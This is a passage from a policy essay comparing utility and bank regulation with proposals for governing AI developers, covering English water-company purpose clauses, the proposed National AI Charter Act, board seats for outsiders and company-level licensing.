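One of the formula's less welcome effects is that it rewards building. A company that invests another $500 million in plant can collect another $40 million a year for its investors, a return of 8%. If they would have accepted 7%, $5 million of that is a bonus. Investors earn nothing extra if the company solves a problem by hiring more repair crews instead of building. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this incentive in 1962.

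A company could also save $50 million by inspecting its lines less often or putting off repairs, rather than by working more efficiently. Until the next review, its investors would gain exactly as much as in the table. The public may not find out how the company saved the money until something breaks.

### The case for treating customers as the owners

In an ordinary company, the shareholders are the residual claimants, who receive whatever is left after the company has met its fixed obligations. They profit if it makes a better product and are the first to lose if it wastes money. This is the standard economic justification for letting them choose the board.

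Kovvali and Macey, in *The Corporate Governance of Public Utilities* (2023), argue that this justification fails for utilities with regulated prices, which supply a third of America's electricity and own nearly all the lines that deliver it. Once the commission resets prices, customers receive the gains from lower costs, and they also benefit from cleaner air or a more reliable supply. Shareholders can lose their investment but can earn no more than the commission allows, which makes them "creditors by another name". They may have even less reason than creditors to want new ideas, because the franchise protects the utility from losing customers to a better company. Kovvali and Macey think this partly explains why utilities avoid risk, resist giving up fossil fuels and work hard to win over their regulators.

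Proposed reforms would put customers' representatives on utility boards and change directors' fiduciary duties. Courts would defer less to directors under the business judgment rule. Regulators would also wall the utility off from its owner's other businesses, so that the owner could not make captive customers subsidize a competitive venture.

The argument is persuasive about who benefits in the long run, but the table shows that it depends on how often prices change. Between price reviews, shareholders are the residual claimants in the ordinary sense. If reviews come every five years, a manager with a three-year bonus plan may never think about the customers' share.

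The scandals that Kovvali and Macey cite support their argument to different degrees. FirstEnergy, an Ohio electric company, admitted in 2021 that it had paid about $60 million to a group controlled by the speaker of the state's House of Representatives, in return for a law making electricity customers bail out two nuclear plants. It had also paid $4.3 million to a man who was about to become the state's chief utility regulator. The company agreed to a $230 million penalty. One would expect this from a business whose profits depend heavily on officials. The plants belonged to a subsidiary that sold power at market prices, so the case is also a good argument for keeping a utility separate from its other businesses. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf, and insurers paid the company $180 million to settle. The customers who were supposed to fund the bailout had no comparable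 claim against the directors, who owed them no fiduciary duty.

The case of PG&E, in California, is more ambiguous. In November 2018 a worn hook broke on one of its transmission lines, which was almost a century old, and started a fire that destroyed the town of Paradise. The company later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. Within three months of the fire, its shares had lost most of their value and it had filed for bankruptcy, so even a board that cared only about shareholders should have wanted the hook checked. Managers may have been cutting maintenance between price reviews, or the directors may not have known the state of the lines. Kovvali and Macey claim only that bad governance was part of the cause.

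They also doubt that their reforms would work, calling them extremely difficult to implement. They conclude that regulators need tighter rules that leave managers less discretion, whomever those managers represent. More competition might help too. New duties for directors would supplement these measures, or serve as a stopgap if regulators failed to act.

One difficulty is that customers disagree. A steel mill wants cheap electricity this year, a family near an old transmission line wants the company to replace it, and people who will move to the state in 2040 have no vote. Another is that customers may not use the power they have. Many rural Americans own their electric utility and elect its board through cooperatives that spread during the New Deal. Jeter (2018) describes governance problems that have persisted in these cooperatives since the 1930s. Fewer than a tenth of members typically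 vote in board elections. Some cooperatives are well run, but if customers who own the whole company often fail to control it, a few seats on an investor-owned company's board would probably give them even less control.

### How a purpose got into English water licenses

England and Wales offer a better test, because regulators there used a license to tell boards what to consider. The government sold the ten regional water and sewerage companies in 1989. Each has a regional monopoly and operates under a license, and the regulator, Ofwat, sets its prices for five years at a time.

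By 2018 the water companies were unpopular, and Ofwat wanted better boards. It had published principles on board leadership in 2014, but companies did not have to follow them. According to Loveday (2018), new draft principles would have had each board set a purpose reflecting the company's position as "a monopoly provider of an essential public service". Under the softer final wording, reported by Loveday (2019), the board "establishes the company's purpose, strategy and values" and must be satisfied that these reflect the needs of everyone the company serves. Ofwat (2019) announced in August that all 17 water companies had agreed to let it add the new objectives to their licenses.

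So the licenses require boards to set a purpose, but don't explicitly say that it must be a public one. Even so, this arrangement comes closer than anything in American banking to meeting the three-part test. It covers every company in the industry, it gives directors something new to consider, and Ofwat can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for breaching its license. But the wording is weak, because a board complies by being satisfied with itself, and an outsider can rarely disprove that it is. Ofwat's follow-up seems to have focused on disclosure. In a later review, Ofwat called public purpose "critical to rebuilding legitimacy" and asked companies to explain more clearly how independent directors challenged management in practice.

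Anglian Water, which serves the east of England, voluntarily went further. In April 2019 the water industry made a voluntary Public Interest Commitment, with targets on leaks, carbon emissions, plastics, affordability and social mobility. Three months later Anglian became the first water company to write the public interest into its articles of association, a British company's governing document. Its chief executive promised that the change would bind "all future owners and investors" (Simpson 2019, *Anglian Water becomes first water company to embed public interest*).

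Anglian Water's *Articles of Association* defined the company's purpose as operating "for the benefit of members as a whole" (its shareholders) while delivering long-term value for customers and communities and seeking good outcomes for the environment and society. Directors had to act in the way they believed most likely to promote this purpose. They also had to consider employees, suppliers, the environment and long-term consequences, but British law already requires directors of ordinary companies to consider almost the same things.

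The new duties were harder to enforce than their wording suggested. The articles allowed only the company itself to sue over them, so a customer with sewage in the garden could not rely on them in court. Whoever held a majority of the shares could appoint or remove any director by signed letter. Under British company law, shareholders can normally rewrite the articles with a 75% vote, so Simpson's promise about future owners was too strong.

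### What happened to pollution and debt

The industry's record since then is poor. The Environment Agency, which polices pollution in England, counted 75 serious incidents by water companies in 2024, up from 47 the year before. *Reforming the water sector* (2026), a report by Parliament's Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, acknowledges that bathing water is cleaner than in 1989 and that companies improved on a range of the agency's measures between 2011 and 2024. But it calls the overall environmental picture "at best, mixed" and criticizes the number of pollution incidents and supply interruptions.

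Anglian has a purpose clause, but in July 2025 it still accepted a £62.8 million enforcement package from Ofwat over failures in how it ran its sewage works and sewers.

Thames Water, the largest company, is close to collapse. In May 2025 Ofwat fined it £122.7 million, including £18.2 million for paying dividends that broke its license conditions. Its debt had reached £19.81 billion by September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Thames Water Debt Reaches £19.81 Billion as Ofwat Reviews Rescue Plan* (2026), and its half-year profit before tax had fallen from £414 million to £156 million. On December 1 its senior creditors offered to write off £6.4 billion, about 40% of the highest-ranking debt, and invest £3.5 billion in new equity. The offer also includes a golden share for the government, according to Reuters' *Thames Water’s creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026).

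None of this proves that the 2019 changes had no effect. Ofwat changed every company's license within a few days, which left no unchanged companies for comparison. Thames had taken on much of its debt long before then, and new sewers take years to build. It is reasonable to conclude that a stated purpose was far too weak to overcome the other pressures on these companies.

One of those pressures came from the way Ofwat set prices. The Independent Water Commission, a government-appointed review that reported in July 2025, criticized a system that began in 2014, under which each company received a single allowance for building, maintenance and daily operations. As in the $50 million problem, a company that spent less than expected on maintenance could count the difference as an efficiency saving and spend the money elsewhere or pay it out as dividends. The Commission also thought that Ofwat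 might have allowed too little for maintenance, so some of the neglect may not have been the companies' choice.

Wales has tried a more drastic change of purpose. Its main water company, Dŵr Cymru Welsh Water, has had no shareholders since 2001 and reinvests any surplus. But in 2024 it agreed to pay about £40 million after Ofwat found that it had misled customers and regulators about its leaks. After comparing companies in Britain and abroad, the Commission concluded that the form of ownership did not seem to be the most important influence on performance, and that strong regulation was critical whatever the form.

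### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In its first week, the government elected in July 2024 got all the water companies to agree to make customers and the environment a primary objective in their articles of association, as Anglian had partly done. *A New Vision for Water* (2026), a policy paper from the environment department, Defra, says that every company has now made the change, and that customers and the environment "now sit at the heart of their objectives and decision-making". It is hard to tell from the articles alone whether they do, and the paper also says that the sector's culture still needs work.

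Six months earlier, the Commission had identified the legal weakness that only a company and its shareholders can enforce its articles. It recommended copying the public-benefit clauses into the licenses, where the regulator could enforce them. *A change in course for the water industry*, a summary by the law firm CMS, gives the suggested wording for England, which would require companies to conduct their business "to deliver long-term value to customers, communities and the environment". This would be much stronger than the 2019 condition, because the regulator would no longer have to ask whether a board was satisfied with its own purpose.

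The Commission was not sure its idea would work. Deciding whether a company has delivered long-term value takes judgment as well as evidence, and companies would want to know in advance what counted as a breach. The Commission still concluded that the option was worth pursuing "if it is practically possible". Campaigners wanted more, and Surfers Against Sewage's *Independent Water Commission* (2025) rated the Commission's plans "poor" on whether companies would operate for public benefit.

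Most of the Commission's other ideas about control came from banking. It wanted supervisors who knew each company well and used their judgment, a power to block unsuitable owners, and a regime to hold senior managers personally accountable. Defra accepted the supervisory approach but promised only to "consider" the accountability regime and to learn from the financial sector's experience with bureaucracy. The Water (Special Measures) Act 2025 already lets Ofwat ban some bonuses and set a fitness test for senior leaders.

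The parliamentary committee is also sceptical of bigger fines. In November 2026 it called for a faster process for turning around failing companies, backed by a "real threat of special administration", in which a court-appointed administrator takes over a company and keeps the water running. It also worried that supervisors who work closely with companies might adopt the companies' views, and wanted strict recruitment rules and outside audits of the new regulator.

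Other changes would give outsiders more influence without altering directors' duties. In *Regional water councils*, Hardy (2026) announced eight councils on which mayors, farmers, businesses and environmental groups will help set priorities for each river basin. The planned Water Bill would repeal rules that keep the government's stake in each major water company below 3%, according to Business Quarter's *Water Bill widens state ownership options* (2026). The government promised the bill by the end of the year but had not introduced it by December 2, when the opposition Liberal Democrats called on the environment secretary to resign if it missed that deadline.

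### Utilities with a purpose in the United States

American utilities have less experience to offer. Green Mountain Power, a Vermont electric company, became a certified B Corp in 2014, but the certification comes from a private nonprofit and does not create a duty that customers can enforce. In *Utilities with Purpose* (2024), Eisen and Payne propose something much stronger than certification. They argue that investor-owned electric companies make climate promises, fail to keep them, and escape the consequences because they have no competitors.

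Under Eisen and Payne's plan, state commissions would require each utility to become a "purpose-driven utility" as a condition of keeping its monopoly. The company would write social and environmental goals into its corporate charter and register again with the commission. Customers could go to court if it violated the charter, which would also check commissions that were too friendly to the companies. Eisen and Payne rejected the public benefit corporation, partly because its enforcement provisions are too weak. They would make the change compulsory because they expect few utilities to volunteer.

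This plan would meet all three conditions of the test within any state that adopted it. It is less certain that a commission could adopt it without a new statute. Eisen and Payne think commissions' existing power to ensure just and reasonable terms of service is enough. A utility would surely reply that power over its prices and service does not include power to rewrite its charter.

A monopoly is also the easiest place to try such a reform. In the example of the two labs, A lost money by putting the public first because B did not. A water or electric company has no such competitor. If it spends more on safety, the regulator can let it raise prices, and its customers cannot leave. Even with this protection, purpose reform has struggled in the English water industry.

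### The case for treating AI as a utility

Sitaraman quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that he sees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". Altman may have meant only that people will buy intelligence by the meter, but a growing number of writers make the comparison in the legal sense.

Sitaraman, a law professor, explains that courts and legislatures identified utilities by family resemblance rather than by a checklist. Utilities tend to supply a service that other activities depend on, and they usually face limited competition, for example because one or a few firms can serve the whole market most cheaply, the service becomes more valuable as more people join, or customers find it hard to switch. Frontier AI has several of these traits. Businesses build products on a few companies' models, and training a new model costs so much that few firms can enter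 the market. But the resemblance is incomplete, because those few firms compete fiercely and customers can often change suppliers.

The supporters mainly want to stop developers and their suppliers from abusing their position. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023) divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A company with power in one layer could use it to favor its own business in another. For example, a model developer might give its own legal-research app a better model than it sells to rival apps. The Accelerator recommends rules against discrimination, requirements that systems work together, and structural separation, which would keep a company in one layer from owning businesses in another.

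Sitaraman stressed in a PBS interview that customers would still pay developers, but a developer could not charge one business more than another for the same thing. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) also list open access and price regulation as possible tools. A 2023 draft of the article had a section on entry restrictions and licensing, but the published version has no separate heading for the topic.

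These tools govern how a developer deals with its customers and rivals, but they would not by themselves change its directors' duties. Kovvali and Macey's work suggests that the usual shareholder-elected board might suit such a company poorly. Their later article, *Private Profits and Public Business*, extends the criticism to companies with bargaining power over the government.

### A duty to serve and a reason to withhold

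Some supporters also hope that utility regulation would make AI safer. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) opens with OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices make known biological weapons. But a utility's central duty is to serve everyone who pays, and a developer with such a model may need to refuse most customers or keep the model to itself.

Cohen similarly argues that utility law is mainly about access to infrastructure and has proved inadequate for newer problems in energy and water. A utility commission can determine whether a household has electricity and what it pays, but that expertise is of little use in deciding whether anyone should have a product at all.

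Utilities do sometimes withhold service for safety. In October 2019, PG&E cut off more than 700,000 homes and businesses, some for days, to avoid starting another fire in high winds. California's commission accepted that a utility may do this as a last resort, but it later penalized PG&E $106 million for handling the shutoffs badly, including by failing to warn many customers. A utility has to justify stopping service, whereas a developer under a safety license has to justify releasing its model.

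A law could combine safety approval with a duty to serve by applying them in order. A safety regulator would first decide whether a developer could release a model, and the duty to serve would begin only after approval. The developer would therefore have no duty to offer a model that the regulator found too dangerous for anyone to use. Airlines already work roughly like this, since they can sell tickets only for flights on aircraft that the regulator has approved.

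The duty to treat customers equally works less well for a model that is safe with some customers and dangerous with others. A model that finds security flaws is useful both to a hospital protecting its computers and to a criminal trying to break into them. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in June 2026, it was choosing its customers, which equal treatment normally forbids. Utility law does let companies treat classes of customers differently if they have a good reason, so a commission could create a class of vetted users. Someone would then have to decide who qualified, and any business that failed the vetting while its competitor passed would have grounds to complain.

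Giving directors a duty to customers could make the problem worse. Suppose that releasing a model six months early would be worth $100 each to a million customers, or $100 million, but would carry a 1% chance of a cyberattack that costs other people $20 billion. The expected harm is $200 million, so the public would be better off waiting. A board that represented customers would release the model anyway, because most of the victims would not be customers. Kovvali and Macey's reform suits an electric company whose customers live near its power lines and breathe the air around its plants, but a frontier model may endanger people who have never used it.

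## What would the National AI Charter Act require of an AI company and its board?

The National AI Charter Act would require every AI company to hold a federal charter before doing business in the United States. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, published the plan on October 1, 2026, as a legislative framework, which is an outline of what a law should contain. As of late November, she had not introduced it as a bill. According to *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), the plan takes its oversight, safety rules and separation from other industries from national bank charters, and its testing before release from the rules for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons.

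Other 2026 proposals contain similar safety terms, but none has comparable board requirements. A chartered company would have to give seats to a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and would have a legal duty to prevent harm to the public.

### Who would need a charter

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress. A new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller companies, check that all companies complied and manage federal testing. Charter fees would fund the Authority, and a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it. Every company would need reapproval after ten years. National bank charters also used to expire, after 20 years, until Congress made them permanent in the 1920s.

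The framework does not define "AI company", so it is very unclear which companies it would cover. JPMorgan Chase, for example, builds its own AI tools. If that made it an AI company, it would need a charter, and one of the charter's terms forbids owning a bank. Congress presumably wouldn't want that result, but a narrow definition, such as one covering only companies that sell AI models, could let a developer keep its most dangerous model for its own staff without needing a charter.

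The $1 billion threshold has a similar problem, because a company's value can cross it in an afternoon of stock trading or, for a start-up, when it raises money. A bill would need to set a date for measuring value and specify whether to count the full value of a large manufacturer with a small AI division.

Congress would probably have to pass a law to approve each large company, which the president could veto, and it might have to pass many such laws. The research firm CB Insights counted 498 privately held AI companies worth at least $1 billion worldwide in 2025. If 300 such companies needed American charters, Congress would have to decide on all 300 at the start and about 30 a year once the system had settled. It enacted fewer than 300 laws in total in 2023 and 2024 combined. Congress could approve companies in batches, but then it would hardly examine each one.

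Congress has voted on individual charters before. The First Bank of the United States closed in 1811 after the Senate tied on renewing its 20-year charter and the vice president voted no. President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the Second Bank's charter in 1832. Both fights were much more about politics and the Constitution than about how safely the banks were run. State legislatures also used to charter ordinary companies one at a time, but most stopped during the nineteenth century, partly because the practice encouraged bribery and favoritism. An AI company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would have a strong incentive to influence a vote on its existence.

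### Tests, shutdown orders and penalties

A company would have to demonstrate the safety of any high-risk system in an isolated government facility and get federal approval before releasing it. Government officials and certified nonprofits could continue testing the system after its release. The company would also have to maintain an emergency shutdown mechanism, which federal safety inspectors could trigger by direct order. This mechanism would work for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but not for copies of an open-weight model that others have already downloaded.

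In *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), an essay for The Capitol Forum's newsletter, Jayapal adds an outright ban on deploying models with "rogue capabilities and catastrophic risks". She includes in this any scenario in which AI could escape human control, help build weapons of mass destruction or "facilitate crime". If a court took "facilitate crime" literally, the ban would cover nearly every general-purpose model, since a model that writes good emails can also write fraudulent ones. A bill would need some measure of how much a model helps criminals and how serious the crimes are.

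Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal writes that the government would shut down companies that refuse the charter's terms, break them or endanger the public. Executives could face criminal consequences for "reckless or repeated offenses". The charter would leave existing federal, state and local law in place. Illegal conduct by an AI company would also violate its charter, with consequences that Jayapal calls serious and mandatory.

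The word "mandatory" might matter because companies may not take such a drastic threat seriously, as the Comptroller found with Maverick National Bank. A law that forced the Authority to act would make its threats more believable. But AI companies, like all large companies, will break some laws in minor ways, and shutting one down over a late filing would punish every business that relied on its models. The penalties would have to increase in steps, as they do for a bank whose capital is falling.

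### Separation from infrastructure and platforms

Companies could own AI infrastructure, such as chips and data centers, or AI systems, but not both. Chartered companies could not operate search engines or social media, or own businesses in sectors including retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. The framework would also prohibit interlocking executive boards, shareholdings in one another and exclusive deals that bundle products. These terms would stop Google from keeping its Gemini models in the same company as its search engine and data centers. They could also undo Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic.

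The banking comparison here is to the Glass–Steagall Act of 1933, which separated commercial banks from investment banks after the 1929 crash. Congress allowed the two kinds of bank to share an owner again in 1999. At an event on December 1, an interviewer asked Jayapal, whose district includes Amazon's headquarters, whether Amazon Web Services would have to divest either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems. She said it would (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*).

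Jayapal expects separation to reduce the dominance of the largest companies and let more responsible competitors emerge. Even if it did, developers could still rush. In the earlier example, labs A and B rushed because each feared losing business to the other, and adding labs C and D would not remove that fear. The testing rules would have to provide most of the restraint on safety.

### Does the duty to prevent harm fall on directors?

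According to Broadband Breakfast, the Act would give "companies" a legal duty to identify and prevent systemic risks and public harm. On that wording, the duty falls on the corporation. If the corporation breached it, the corporation would pay or close, and directors would suffer only through their shares, jobs and reputations. Schwarcz's public governance duty would instead make directors themselves liable for damages.

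A duty on the company would still affect its directors indirectly, because they may not knowingly cause it to break the law. An ordinary safety rule forbids something specific, and a board that obeys it can disregard any other harm. A general duty to prevent public harm would be much wider, so directors might have to weigh harms that no specific rule covers. If managers told the board that a new model would probably help criminals attack hospitals, and the board approved it for the revenue, the directors could be knowingly causing the company to violate its charter.

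The indirect version has two weaknesses. Stockholders would normally sue on the company's behalf, but they may have profited from a release that harmed outsiders. They would also have to show something close to bad faith, so directors who believed a reassuring safety report would face little risk of liability, even if the report was poor.

A bill could close this gap in a sentence or two by stating that each director owes the duty personally and that the Authority can enforce it. It would also have to replace the word "prevent", because no director can guarantee that a model used by millions of people will never harm anyone. It would be more sensible to require directors to take reasonable steps, as Britain's Senior Managers Regime does.

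### The certifications and the safety officer

The clearest personal duties in the framework fall on executives, who would have to certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 already requires chief executives and finance chiefs of listed American companies to certify their financial reports in a similar way, and willfully certifying a false report can bring up to 20 years in prison.

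Convicting someone is difficult, because prosecutors must prove what the person knew. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive tried under the Sarbanes–Oxley provision, over a $2.7 billion accounting fraud at the hospital company. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and several testified against Scrushy, who denied knowing about the fraud. A jury acquitted him in 2005.

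Perjury about AI safety would be even harder to prove. Accountants have detailed standards for what counts as revenue, but researchers disagree about how to tell whether a model is safe. People commit perjury only if they state something they don't believe, so an executive who is sincerely overconfident hasn't committed it. The certifications would work better if they covered facts, such as which tests the company ran, what the results were and whether anyone on the safety staff objected. Executives who must sign for such facts tend to ask their subordinates to sign first, which at least leaves a record of who knew what.

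Each company would also have an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board. The officer could then give the board bad news that the chief executive doesn't want to hear. The officer's independence would depend on who sets their pay and who can fire them. The job could also sit empty, as the chief risk officer's job at Silicon Valley Bank did for about eight months of 2022. A charter could require the company to fill a vacancy within a month or stop releasing models until it did.

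### Whom would the new directors serve?

Under American corporate law, a director chosen by one investor or group normally owes the same duties as every other director, to the corporation and its stockholders as a whole. Unless a bill changed this, the three new directors, including the union representative and the public-interest advocate, would owe those duties too, rather than special duties to the union or the public. At a public benefit corporation, every director would also have to balance the public's interests.

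Elson and Goossen (2016), in *The Government's giant shadow in the boardroom*, describe the conflict that government-appointed directors can face. Such a director is under pressure to serve the government's aims, perhaps by saving jobs, but the law requires loyalty to shareholders. A director who puts the government's aims first risks a shareholder lawsuit, while one who doesn't will disappoint the people who made the appointment. Elson and Goossen call the position impossible. They add that the other directors may give in to the government's representative for fear of what regulators could do to them.

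In everyday decisions, a public-interest director who wants to delay a model can usually defend the delay as good for shareholders too. A conflict arises when a release would benefit shareholders, even after the cost of lawsuits, but harm everyone else. The seat exists for such cases, yet the director would have a legal duty to the shareholders rather than the public.

Other speakers on a panel that Elson moderated in October 2015 gave reasons for and against changing the duty. Edward Rock, a law professor, warned that adding public goals to directors' fiduciary duties could undermine a system that works tolerably well. He also thought that giving regulatory tasks to part-time directors would crowd out their other work, such as advising on strategy. Mary Schapiro, a former chair of the SEC, disliked the idea of government directors but thought bank regulators and boards had much in common,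 since both want the bank to survive. Laban Jackson, a director of JPMorgan Chase, said he worked for the shareholders because they had elected him, though the bank also had 180 regulators around the world.

Jackson's remark suggests that how directors are chosen could matter as much as the wording of their duty. If shareholders elect the public-interest advocate from management's list, they can choose somebody agreeable. If the Authority appoints the advocate, the advocate will be more independent of the company but less independent of the president. A union could elect its own representative, but that person's first concern might be layoffs. Employees of AI developers also often own shares, so they may profit from a quick release.

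The new directors' influence also depends on how many other seats the board has. Suppose the three of them join seven shareholder-elected directors. If all three oppose a risky release, they need only two of the seven to agree with them, because a 5–5 tie defeats the motion. If there were 17 shareholder-elected directors, they would need seven of them to agree. A company could therefore dilute the new directors' votes by enlarging its board, unless the law fixed their share of the seats.

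### Elizabeth Warren's charter for every large company

The closest precedent is the Accountable Capitalism Act, which Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in August 2018. It would have required every American company with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to obtain a federal charter from a new office in the Commerce Department. The companies would have kept their state incorporation but also had to follow the charter's terms. The bill never came to a vote.

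| | National AI Charter Act framework | Accountable Capitalism Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a charter | Every AI company | Every company with over $1 billion in revenue |
| Who grants it | Congress at $1 billion in value, a new authority below that | An office in the Commerce Department |
| Seats for outsiders | Safety specialist, union representative, public-interest advocate | At least 40% of directors elected by employees |
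| Who owes the public duty | The company | The directors |
| Main enforcement | Shutdown, possible criminal penalties for executives | Shareholder suits, loss of charter for repeated and egregious lawbreaking |

Unlike the AI framework, Warren's bill put the duty on directors, who would have had to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of employees, customers, communities and others the company affected. Warren borrowed this duty from state laws on benefit corporations, along with their main weakness, which is that only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests. State attorneys general could have asked the federal government to revoke a charter, but only over a record of serious illegal conduct, so a board that lawfully ignored the public would have faced little risk.

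Two of the bill's other terms would be useful in an AI charter. The first would have barred directors and executives from selling company shares within five years of receiving them, or within three years of a stock buyback. An executive who must hold shares for five years gains less from a launch that lifts the price for a month. The second would have required 75% of directors to approve political spending, so employee directors, with 40% of the seats, could have blocked it on their own. If an AI charter required the same 75% for releasing a high-risk model, the three new directors on the ten-seat board could together block a release, because the other seven make up only 70%.

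Warren's bill would have left shareholders with their profits and most of the board seats, so Kevin Williamson of *National Review* exaggerated when he attacked it as a plan to nationalize everything. But it would have given Washington power over thousands of companies that make nothing especially dangerous. Jayapal can justify her charter more easily by pointing to the particular dangers of AI. However, a five-person start-up that builds a scheduling app might also need a charter, and the justification is weaker in that case.

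### How presidential appointees have worked

The United States has put government directors on private boards several times, with poor results. The president appointed five of the 25 directors of the Second Bank of the United States. Nicholas Biddle, who ran the bank, kept them off the committees that made important decisions. In 1833 four of them reported to President Jackson that the bank was spending money on political publications. Although they had probably done what the public would want from a public director, the Senate, where the bank had many supporters, refused to confirm them for another term.

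The Union Pacific Railroad also had government directors. One of them, Congressman James Brooks, obtained shares in Crédit Mobilier, the construction company that the railroad's insiders were using to enrich themselves. The House censured him for it in 1873.

In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company, to run communications satellites. The U.S. president appointed three of its 15 directors. The first three appointees were the chairman of General Motors, the president of the University of California and George Meany, the head of the country's largest federation of unions. The statute gave them no duties beyond those of the other 12 directors, no staff and no instructions about whose interests to represent.

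Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, is the most relevant case because its failure endangered the whole economy. The president appointed five of its 18 directors, and from 1992 the law reserved a board seat for someone with a record of representing consumers or providing housing for poorer families. The company nevertheless overstated its profits by $6.3 billion in the years up to 2004. President George W. Bush stopped filling the five seats that year. In 2008 Congress abolished them, and the government took over the company because it had too little capital to survive its losses on mortgages.

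By then the presidential appointees had been gone for four years, so they can't be blamed for its final gambles, but they did sit on the board during the accounting scandal. They served one-year terms, hardly long enough to understand such a complicated business, and critics saw the seats as rewards for political allies. These cases suggest that a minority seat achieves little if its holder has the usual duty, depends on management for information and owes the job to a politician. They are weaker evidence about a director with a separate duty, a long term and a right to take problems to the regulator, because none of the four companies had one.

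### German worker-directors

Evidence on worker representatives is much better. Large German companies have a management board that runs the company and a supervisory board that appoints and oversees the managers. Workers have long elected a third or more of the supervisory board at many companies. In August 1994 Germany dropped the one-third requirement for new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. Two otherwise similar companies could therefore have different boards for decades because one had incorporated a few months earlier.

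*Labor in the Boardroom*, a 2021 paper by the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, used this accident to compare companies that incorporated shortly before the change with those that incorporated shortly after it. As a check, it also looked at limited liability companies, which the change did not affect. Worker-directors had no measurable effect on wages and did not clearly reduce profits. They did not reduce investment either, and companies that had them seem to have built up more capital.

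These results weaken the common prediction that worker-directors would raise their own pay at the company's expense. They also suggest that a one-third minority doesn't change a company's behavior much. German law requires worker-directors, like all directors, to act in the company's interest, and German workers already had other ways to be heard. The study covered mostly small companies and did not measure harm to outsiders, so it can't show whether a union representative would make an AI developer more careful with the public.

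Volkswagen is one discouraging example. Workers' representatives hold half of the 20 seats on its supervisory board, and the state of Lower Saxony, which owns about 20% of the company, has two more. Members not chosen by private shareholders therefore held a majority when Volkswagen was fitting millions of diesel cars with software that cheated on pollution tests. Elson and Goossen report the view that the state's role contributed to the company's bad culture, and Elson wondered whether preserving jobs in Lower Saxony had come before everything else. The supervisory board may not have known about the software, but either way no one on it effectively represented the public's interest in clean air.

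### Support and opposition

Jayapal has made the fullest case for the framework herself, in an essay that begins with a 19-year-old who, by her account, died after a chatbot gave him false medical information about drugs. She argues that harms from AI spread too fast for the government to address them afterwards, and that companies treat fines as a cost of business. She also thinks that lobbyists have defeated earlier reforms by splitting them into separate fights over privacy, children, workers and competition, so her framework covers all of these. It would also tax the profits big technology companies made from personal data and use the money for direct payments to Americans.

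The bill's breadth could also work against her. A narrow safety bill mostly worries frontier developers, but this one would give cloud providers, search engines, social networks, advertisers and start-ups that don't want to bargain with a union a shared reason to fight it. A bill with only the charter, the testing and the board duties would have fewer opponents, but it would lose the supporters who care mainly about privacy or jobs.

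On *Organized Money*, a podcast from the liberal magazine *The American Prospect*, Dayen (2026) introduced the framework sympathetically and called corporate charters an "old but reliable" way to regulate. Two weeks before the framework appeared, Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argued for independent standards and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. The objection to White House control applies to the Charter Authority, because a president could probably dismiss its leaders. Having Congress charter the biggest companies would reduce that control only partly, since the president could veto their charters.

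Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills when they take control of Congress in January 2027 (AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026). They will face stiff opposition from the Trump administration (McQue, *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, 2026). Jayapal has tried to break up technology companies before. In 2021 the House Judiciary Committee, of which she is a member, approved her bipartisan bill to stop dominant online platforms from owning businesses that created conflicts of interest, but it never became law.

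## Which parts of the bank and utility models fit AI developers?

Several parts of the bank model fit AI developers well. Because a few large companies do the riskiest work, a regulator can license the company, and officials who know each company can watch work the public never sees. Regulators could also block a developer's next model or remove its managers, and both threats are more credible than a threat to close the company. Other parts fit less well. Nobody has a measure of AI safety as simple as a capital ratio, AI developers have nothing like deposit insurance to lose, and no government has had to close a frontier developer while keeping its customers supplied. Utility law is less useful for safety because its main tools control prices and access.

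### Why license the company?

Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast drugs with financial services. A pill rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to approve the pill. A bank's customers depend on how the bank behaves every day, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. AI is closer to banking because a developer can connect a released model to new tools or give it more time to think, and attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards. An approval may therefore be a poor guide to the model's risk six months later.

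Their sample law would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI, a figure meant only as an illustration. This would exclude a bank that builds a fraud detector or a start-up that sells a scheduling app. A definition like this would fill a gap in the National AI Charter Act framework, which never defines an "AI company".

Spending is also easier to count than computing power. To apply a computing threshold, officials would have to decide whether to include the power a developer used for generating training data, for failed runs and, if a model keeps learning after its release, for running the model. If the law instead covered any model with dangerous abilities, a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for them.

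A company might try to stay under $1 billion by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that bank regulators and courts already have tests for firms under common control, and that the trick would be obvious in such a small industry. But if a dangerous ability costs one developer billions this year, a company behind the frontier may soon be able to reproduce it for $200 million. They admit that they have no very good answer to this, though they briefly discuss a partial fix, a law that also covers any company that has trained a sufficiently large model.

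### Models that never go on sale

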